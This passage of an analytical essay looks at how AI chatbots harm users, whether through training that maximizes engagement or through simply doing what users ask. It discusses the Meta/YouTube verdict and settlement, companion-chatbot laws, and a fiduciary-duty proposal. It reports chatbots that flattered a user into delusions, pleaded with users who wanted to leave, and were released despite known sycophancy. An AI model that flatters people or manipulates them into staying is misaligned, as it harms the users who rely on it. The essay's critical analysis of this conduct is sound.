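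One client, Jacob Irwin, a 31-year-old cybersecurity worker, repeatedly doubted ChatGPT's claim that he had discovered a theory to bend time. According to Jain, ChatGPT assured him that he had surpassed Einstein, and he later spent time in medical and mental health facilities against his will. If he asked for help with the theory because of those assurances, that was an induced request.

Stein takes the argument further: "Attention is about where you focus. Attachment is about who you are." If a chatbot can change who someone is, an investigator can't ask the person who existed before what he sincerely wanted.

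Jain's cases are a good reason to read a user's conversations from the beginning. The distinction still holds, because requests prompted by a system that seeks more use already count towards the harm from maximizing use. The cases also don't show that a usage target caused the growth in use, because Jain hears from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, and use of an assistant that only does what it is asked can grow too.

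Stein's point limits what an investigator can conclude about an individual. If a man has used a companion chatbot for two years, there may be no way to tell whether his wish for its company every night is his own. The investigator should then leave open whether the harm came from the chatbot doing only what he asked, but can still examine whether it was built to maximize use, because that doesn't depend on whether his wish is sincere.

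### Protecting people before the cause is known

A parent whose child is in danger does not need to know whether the harm came from a usage target, and two proposals for protecting children do not depend on knowing this. Steyer wants nobody under 18 to use AI for companionship. Bernstein argues that the proposed "bans" on companion bots for children are really recalls, which would set a minimum level of safety that every competitor would have to meet.

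Urgent action should come before identifying the source of the harm. A carmaker can recall a model whose brakes fail before its engineers know why, but it can't safely sell the car again until they find out. A company that wanted to bring back a companion app would face the same problem. If the danger came from a missing crisis check, removing a usage reward would leave the next child no safer. Urgency is a reason to postpone the question of source, but it has no bearing on whether there are two sources.

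### An excuse for companies

Separating the two sources could also help companies avoid blame. Companies hold the training records and test results, so they can keep these private, say nobody has proved that a chatbot was built to maximize use, and attribute the harm to what the user typed. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Supplementary Report* (2026) finds little scientific evidence so far that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, but it also describes obstacles to learning more about the risks.

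This is a serious objection to how people might use the distinction, and the answer depends on the burden of proof. In the invented calculation, an investigator who searched for a record that the company chose versions by usage, and found none, would lower the probability that it did so from 50% to only 41%. If the company had refused to open its files, the lack of a record would mean even less. The investigator should then answer the usage question with "unknown" rather than "no". A sincere request also does not clear a company whose product should have refused it.

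Treating the two sources as one also gives companies an excuse. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), for example, blamed "engagement-at-all-cost products" for failing to offer help to suicidal users. A company can answer by denying that it pursues engagement at all costs, without explaining why the help was missing. Turley could likewise tell Heath that OpenAI had no reason to maximize time in the product, and not discuss the effects of training on users' ratings.

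Separating the two sources of harm might strengthen some lawsuits. Simpson expects some plaintiffs to allege undue influence, meaning that a chatbot dominated someone so completely that the person made a decision against their will. He thinks these claims would be hard to win, because the influencer has to benefit from the decision and he can't see what the benefit would be. If the decision was to keep talking, and the company had chosen that version of the chatbot because it kept people talking, the plaintiff could point to the extra use as the benefit.

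## Choosing remedies that fit the source

Remedies for harm from maximizing use have to change the developer's goal. If the woman's companion app offered writing lessons, it would still keep her up at night. When the harm comes from faithful service, the service itself has to change, which usually means that some people get less of what they ask for. If the maker of her general-purpose assistant stopped counting return visits, the assistant would still write every difficult message she asked for, and she would still lose the ability to write them herself.

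### Taking usage out of rewards and release decisions

The most direct remedy for engagement optimization is to stop basing the product's training, selection and design on how much people use it. This has to apply at every stage, because a rule that covers only rewards can miss other uses of the same data. Meta's team, for example, kept predictions of user behaviour out of its reinforcement-learning reward but used them to pick training examples, so such a rule would have changed little.

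A developer still needs some usage figures, because a sudden fall may be the first sign that a new version crashes on older phones. It would be safer to treat a fall as a reason to look for a fault, and to ignore it if engineers find none, than to block every release that lowers use. Blocking those releases would still select for usage, even if a rise were never accepted as a reason to release a version, because a chatbot that said goodnight promptly when users wanted to leave would lower use and never be released.

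The developer also needs a measure other than use for choosing between versions. User ratings are the easiest substitute, but training a chatbot on approval makes it flatter people, which would replace one source of harm with another. Better measures include whether people finished what they came to do and whether they later thought the time was well spent. Both cost more to collect than a count of visits.

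Outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a promise to drop usage measures unless someone audits the company. An auditor would need the definition of every reward, the instructions to annotators, the measures recorded in each A/B test and the reasons for each release. Even a thorough audit would miss selection by the market, as with the start-up that survived because its character happened to sulk, which kept people using it.

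Ignoring return visits when comparing versions of a chatbot barely reduces users' autonomy, since it doesn't involve refusing them anything. It may make the chatbot somewhat less useful, because the developer may take longer to notice that a version is better.

### Banning replies that resist a goodbye

A ban on replies that press users to stay targets behaviour, so a regulator could enforce it without seeing any training records. Inspectors could repeat the farewell audit by sending each app a few hundred goodbyes and counting such replies. The ban would also cover an app that had learned this behaviour from romantic fiction.

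A rule against chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye would need exceptions. If someone writes a goodbye that reads like a suicide note, the app should not simply say goodnight. Some users want a character who hates partings, so pleading is part of what they asked for, at least until they stop playing. A workable rule could let the character plead within a scene but require the app to end the scene when the user presses an exit button or plainly says they are leaving.

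The ban would miss methods that keep people in a conversation before they try to leave, such as a cliffhanger at bedtime. A developer that still wanted more use would have a reason to look for such methods, so a ban works best if usage measures are removed too.

### The verdict against Meta and YouTube

Liability gives companies a financial reason to change their designs. Its most important test so far was a social media case in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable on March 25, 2026, for harm to a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court documents. *Instagram and YouTube found liable in landmark social media addiction trial* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that she began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. Her lawyers blamed endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Meta replied that she had struggled for other reasons, including a turbulent home life. YouTube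 said she had watched its short videos for an average of about a minute a day.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and Meta owes 70% of the total, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). Meta earns its $4.2 million share in about 37 minutes, based on the 2025 profit of about $165 million a day reported in The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate*. But thousands of similar suits are pending, and a thousand such awards would cost Meta $4.2 billion.

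Because Section 230 covers other people's posts, the jurors had to ignore the content of what K.G.M. saw. In the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026), they found Meta negligent in designing or operating Instagram, and found that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. They also found that Meta knew or should have known of the danger to minors, that a reasonable company would have warned users, and that the lack of a warning contributed to the harm. Their form for YouTube records the same finding of negligence.

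None of the seven questions on Meta's verdict form concerned whether the company had aimed to raise usage. K.G.M.'s lawyers argued that it had, but a jury could answer "yes" to all seven about a company that had merely been careless. Under California law, punitive damages require worse conduct than carelessness, but they don't require a usage target. The verdict therefore establishes that the design was dangerous and a warning was missing, but does not establish whether Meta aimed to raise usage. Because negligence doesn't require that aim, negligence law could also apply to an assistant that only did what it was asked, if its maker should have foreseen the danger and gave no warning.

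The verdict may be overturned on appeal. Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused a new trial in June and held that Section 230 doesn't cover the companies' design choices, according to CNA's *Google and Meta denied new trial in youth social media addiction case*. Meta appealed in July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube followed within days. Meta then settled with both teenagers in the next Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). Institutions have had less success than individuals. A California appeals court refused in November to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Curley (2026) in *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

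The Nation expects the verdict to help people who sue over companion chatbots, though the comparison is imperfect. An endless feed works the same way whatever it shows, so jurors can judge it without considering the posts. When a chatbot writes that it has one more thing to tell the user, that sentence is both the feature and the content, so jurors could hardly judge one without the other. This difference may help plaintiffs, because a chatbot's maker will find it harder than Meta did to argue that somebody else wrote the harmful words.

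### Meta's settlement with the states

On August 26, 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle a federal suit in which states accused it of designing Facebook and Instagram to drive compulsive use by children (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*). Meta denies the allegations, and the settlement sets no precedent for other courts.

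Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., and only a parent can lift either. Meta will also mute notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts from minors and offer them a feed not personalized by an algorithm. DT Next's *Changes to Facebook, Instagram are key part of Meta’s $17B settlement* adds that teenagers will see a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and may take concerns to the attorneys general.

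Most of these terms limit how much teenagers use the apps. They should reduce harm from long hours regardless of what caused those hours, much as XiaoIce's 30-minute cut-off did. Only the feed that teenagers can opt into changes how Meta selects what people see. The announced terms don't forbid Meta from keeping whichever feature brings people back. EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) makes the related criticism that the deal doesn't change the data practices behind the harm.

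The settlement addresses competition, which an audit of one company can't do. If YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour, the night block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., and Meta's payment rises. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) interprets the payment term as protecting Meta in case its rivals refuse. A similar clause could help the makers of companion apps, who fear that a safer product would lose users to a rival's product that tries harder to keep them.

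### Changing what an assistant does with a request

When an assistant causes harm by doing only what the user asks, the developer has no bad aim to correct, and every remedy has the assistant do something different from what the user asked, or something more.

| Change to the service | How it could prevent harm | Cost in autonomy | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tutoring mode that withholds answers | The user gets practice | She can't have the answer when she wants it | It slows people who need only the result |
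| A question about longer aims | The assistant learns which skills she wants to keep | Small, if it asks once | It interrupts, and she may answer carelessly |
| A limit she sets in advance | Her earlier plan restrains a later impulse | It overrides a later wish that may be just as sincere | It can block help on an urgent day |
| A reminder | She sees a total that single requests hide | Almost none | People learn to dismiss it |
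| Measuring outcomes weeks later | The developer finds out which other changes users need | The developer has to follow people more closely | It takes users' time and mostly helps later users |

Tutoring modes are the remedy with the best evidence, since one prevented most of the lost learning in the Turkish classrooms. But they help only people who keep using them. If students can switch the mode off with a click, those who most want answers will do so first. If students can't switch it off, it gets in the way when they already understand the method and want to check a result.

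Asking users about their aims takes little of their time if the assistant remembers the answer. Suppose the insurance trainee needs five seconds to say how many reports she expects to write unaided. Asking once would let the assistant know whether she is likely to write 50 or 500, while asking before each of 200 reports would take nearly 17 minutes. She may guess wrong, so it would make sense to ask again when she changes jobs.

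Limits work better if lifting them takes time. Suppose the trainee is present-biased and allows herself one delegated report a week. When she wants to delegate a second, she would lift an ordinary limit immediately, just as she drops her Sunday plans on Monday. If lifting it takes a day's notice, it won't save her half an hour today, so she keeps the limit. She can still change her mind, but not in time to meet an unexpected deadline that day, when the limit may do her more harm than the practice does her good.

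Reminders have to match the harm. A notice after an hour of use won't help a student who gets a finished essay in forty seconds. A reminder that the assistant wrote her last thirty essays would be more useful.

Measuring outcomes later doesn't prevent harm by itself, but without it a developer can't know whether the other changes work. The developer would have to compare randomly chosen groups and include people who had stopped using the product. Testing people without the product's help is also safer than surveying them, because a system trained to raise people's later satisfaction could learn to influence how they remember their use.

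### What the companion laws target

California and New York have passed laws on companion chatbots, but these laws mostly address harms that come neither from maximizing use nor from doing only what users ask. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), known as SB 243, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content and to tell people they are talking to a machine if they could reasonably think otherwise. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

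The final text contains no rule on engagement. Legislators dropped a ban on unpredictable rewards that might encourage excessive use, which is described in BillTrack50's automated summary of an earlier draft, *Companion chatbots* (2025). They also dropped regular third-party audits, which are described in an analysis by the California State Assembly. The ban would have come closer than the audits to a remedy for maximizing use, though it targeted only one technique and would not have changed the developer's measures. A follow-up bill, SB 300, cleared a committee in August 2026. It would restrict manipulative engagement techniques, according to Mills's *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (2026).

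New York's law also requires a crisis protocol (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025). A companion must also tell users that it is not human at the start of a conversation, though this opening notice is required at most once a day, and must repeat the notice every three hours if the conversation continues. The rule covers adults as well as children (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). The notice might have helped Thongbue Wongbandue, who believed that a Meta character was a woman, but it would do little for users who stay up late talking to a chatbot they already know is a machine.

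The Connecticut General Assembly went further in *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as SB 5. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five*, when operators have reason to believe a user is under 18, they must prevent companions from using manipulative techniques intended to extend engagement, such as encouraging isolation from family. If courts read "intended" strictly, an operator could argue that its character learned clingy behavior from fiction and that nobody intended it to extend engagement. The law also leaves "inappropriate emotional dependence" undefined, so companies may not know how much warmth it permits.

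Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 address the developer's aim most directly. They would bar providers of humanlike services from making dependence a design goal, require a pop-up after two hours of continuous use, and stop companion services from obstructing users who want to leave. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban applies whether the distortion is the objective or only the effect, so a regulator need not prove that the company aimed to increase use.

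| Rule | Main target | A harm it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Missing crisis protocols and sexual content for minors | An adult losing an hour's sleep to a delayed goodnight |
| New York's statute | Missing crisis protocols and belief that the companion is human | A child who chats for two hours every night |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Harmful behaviour towards minors, including attempts to extend use | A lonely adult whose companion discourages friendships |
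| China's 2025 draft | Dependence as a design goal and obstacles to leaving | Lost skill from an assistant with no such goal |
| The EU's AI Act | Manipulation and deception | Accurate reassurance that keeps a disorder going |

None of these rules would have helped the woman keep her ability to write. For adults, that omission is probably right, because it would be hard to justify a law that stopped an assistant from writing a letter for someone who wanted one. Schools, employers and users can better decide which skills matter. The lack of protection against chatbots built to maximize use is harder to defend, since California and New York leave a company free to train a companion, even one for children, on a reward like Chai's.

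### What companies tell their models

Company rules cover more everyday requests than the laws do. Anthropic's constitution allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, and Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because the contact does them good. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, forbids the assistant to pursue revenue for OpenAI as an end in itself and says it should support users' ties with other people.

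When the woman asks for a letter to her landlord, Anthropic's standard gives Claude a reason to find out whether she wants to keep the skill. OpenAI's rules on revenue and human ties give no such reason, because the letter threatens neither, so an assistant following them would most likely just write it. Anthropic's standard could protect her better, but Claude would have to guess what she would think later. If it guessed wrong, she would either get an unwanted question or lose a skill.

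Both documents set rules for the model's behavior, but neither covers how staff choose which version to release. OpenAI released HH despite its own rule against flattery, so a rule for the model needs a matching rule for releases.

### A duty of loyalty

A fiduciary, such as a trustee, manages another person's interests and owes that person special duties. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, Benjamin Lange argues that developers owe such duties to people who use an assistant over long periods. The developer controls a system that affects these users' judgment, health and time, and they can't inspect it. By building an assistant that seems attentive to their interests, the developer also invites them to rely on it.

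The duty of loyalty forbids the developer to put its own interests ahead of the user's. A trustee who invests trust money in a venture from which she personally profits breaches this duty even if the venture succeeds, because she had a conflict of interest. In the same way, a company that lets retention shape a model's replies is in breach even if no user has been harmed. Investigators would not have to prove harm, which is the hardest step in many investigations. Chai's paper documents a reward for usage but not a harm, and the reward could be enough to establish a breach.

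According to Lange, a metric that tracks whether users benefited creates no conflict. Users' ratings measure benefit imperfectly, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the company knows the ratings are misleading and doesn't correct the error because doing so would reduce use. OpenAI knew GG was too agreeable when it restored it, but said it did so to keep other improvements. On that account, the decision may have been a failure of care but was not a failure of loyalty.

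A developer with a conflict of interest must eliminate it. If that is impossible, the developer must keep it from influencing decisions, for instance by separating retention staff from those who design training and by recording the reasons for each decision. If this also fails, the developer must stop the activity. Lange doubts that companies can yet separate engagement from what they train models to do. Lange seems too pessimistic about training, because Chai's control group talked to a version without the usage reward. The doubt is more plausible for the company as a whole, which still needs people to renew their subscriptions.

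Critics of earlier proposals to make digital platforms fiduciaries argued that the duties would be hard to enforce at scale and might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his proposal to extended use of assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation. He also offers it as a guide to how companies should organize themselves rather than as a basis for individual lawsuits. A court that adopted it would have to decide what a user can claim when a breach has done no harm.

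#### Where no conflict exists

If the woman's assistant wasn't built to maximize use and its developer gains nothing from her decline, the developer has met its duty of loyalty. But it also has a separate duty of care, which requires it to look for harms that build up too slowly for users to notice. A developer that could have detected such a pattern but didn't look breaches that duty. This developer would therefore have to find out whether people who delegate all their writing lose the ability to write. That would require observing them more closely, which Lange acknowledges is a form of power over them.

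The proposal is less clear about what should happen next. Under the duty of good faith, a developer may not remake an assistant to fit its own view of how people should use it, even if that view is correct and the change loses money. In Lange's example, an assistant starts to resist requests more often, but nobody has found a pattern of harm. Once monitoring finds one, the duty of care calls for a response, but good faith still requires a strong justification and, where possible, a setting that lets the user choose.

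The developer can meet both duties by telling the woman what it has found and offering to coach her, while letting the assistant keep writing her messages if she declines. The proposal would ensure that someone looks for the loss and tells her about it, but would not prevent it against her wishes. Developers have more freedom with new products because nobody yet relies on an earlier version. For example, a company could launch a tutor that withholds answers without breaching any of these duties.

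### A homework assistant

Suppose a company sells schools a homework assistant that pupils use every day. After a term, these pupils do worse in tests than pupils in classes without it. The company picks the version that gets the most daily use, and the assistant gives a full solution to anyone who asks, so both sources may contribute to the harm. The companion laws would help little, because pupils use the assistant for twenty minutes at a time and would never see a three-hour reminder.

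The school district has the company supply four versions and assigns them to classes at random for a term. The table gives invented results, in test points relative to classes with no assistant.

| | Full answers on request | Hints until the pupil has made an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Version chosen by daily use | −8 | −1 |
| Version chosen without usage data | −6 | +1 |

Removing the usage measure recovers 2 points, and switching to hints recovers 7. Most of the loss therefore comes from giving pupils the answers they sincerely want, so hints are the more important remedy. They do inconvenience a pupil who has understood the method and wants to check her answer, because she has to make an attempt first. Teachers could unlock full solutions for pupils like her. The objection that hints are paternalistic is weaker here than it would be for the trainee, because these are children who do homework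 to learn.

Some pupils will go elsewhere for answers. If the district changed only to hints, and 30% of pupils switched to a general-purpose chatbot that set them back 6 points, the average would be 2.5 points below classes with no assistant. That is still better than the 6-point loss from removing only the usage measure.

The district should still insist on removing the usage measure too. Hints make the assistant less convenient, so daily use will probably fall. A company that chose versions by daily use would favour whichever one switched from hints to full answers soonest, so full answers could return within a few releases. Choosing by pupils' ratings could have the same effect, because pupils who want answers will rate hinting versions lower. The contract should instead require the company to choose versions by how well pupils do on short tests, taken without the assistant a few weeks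 later.
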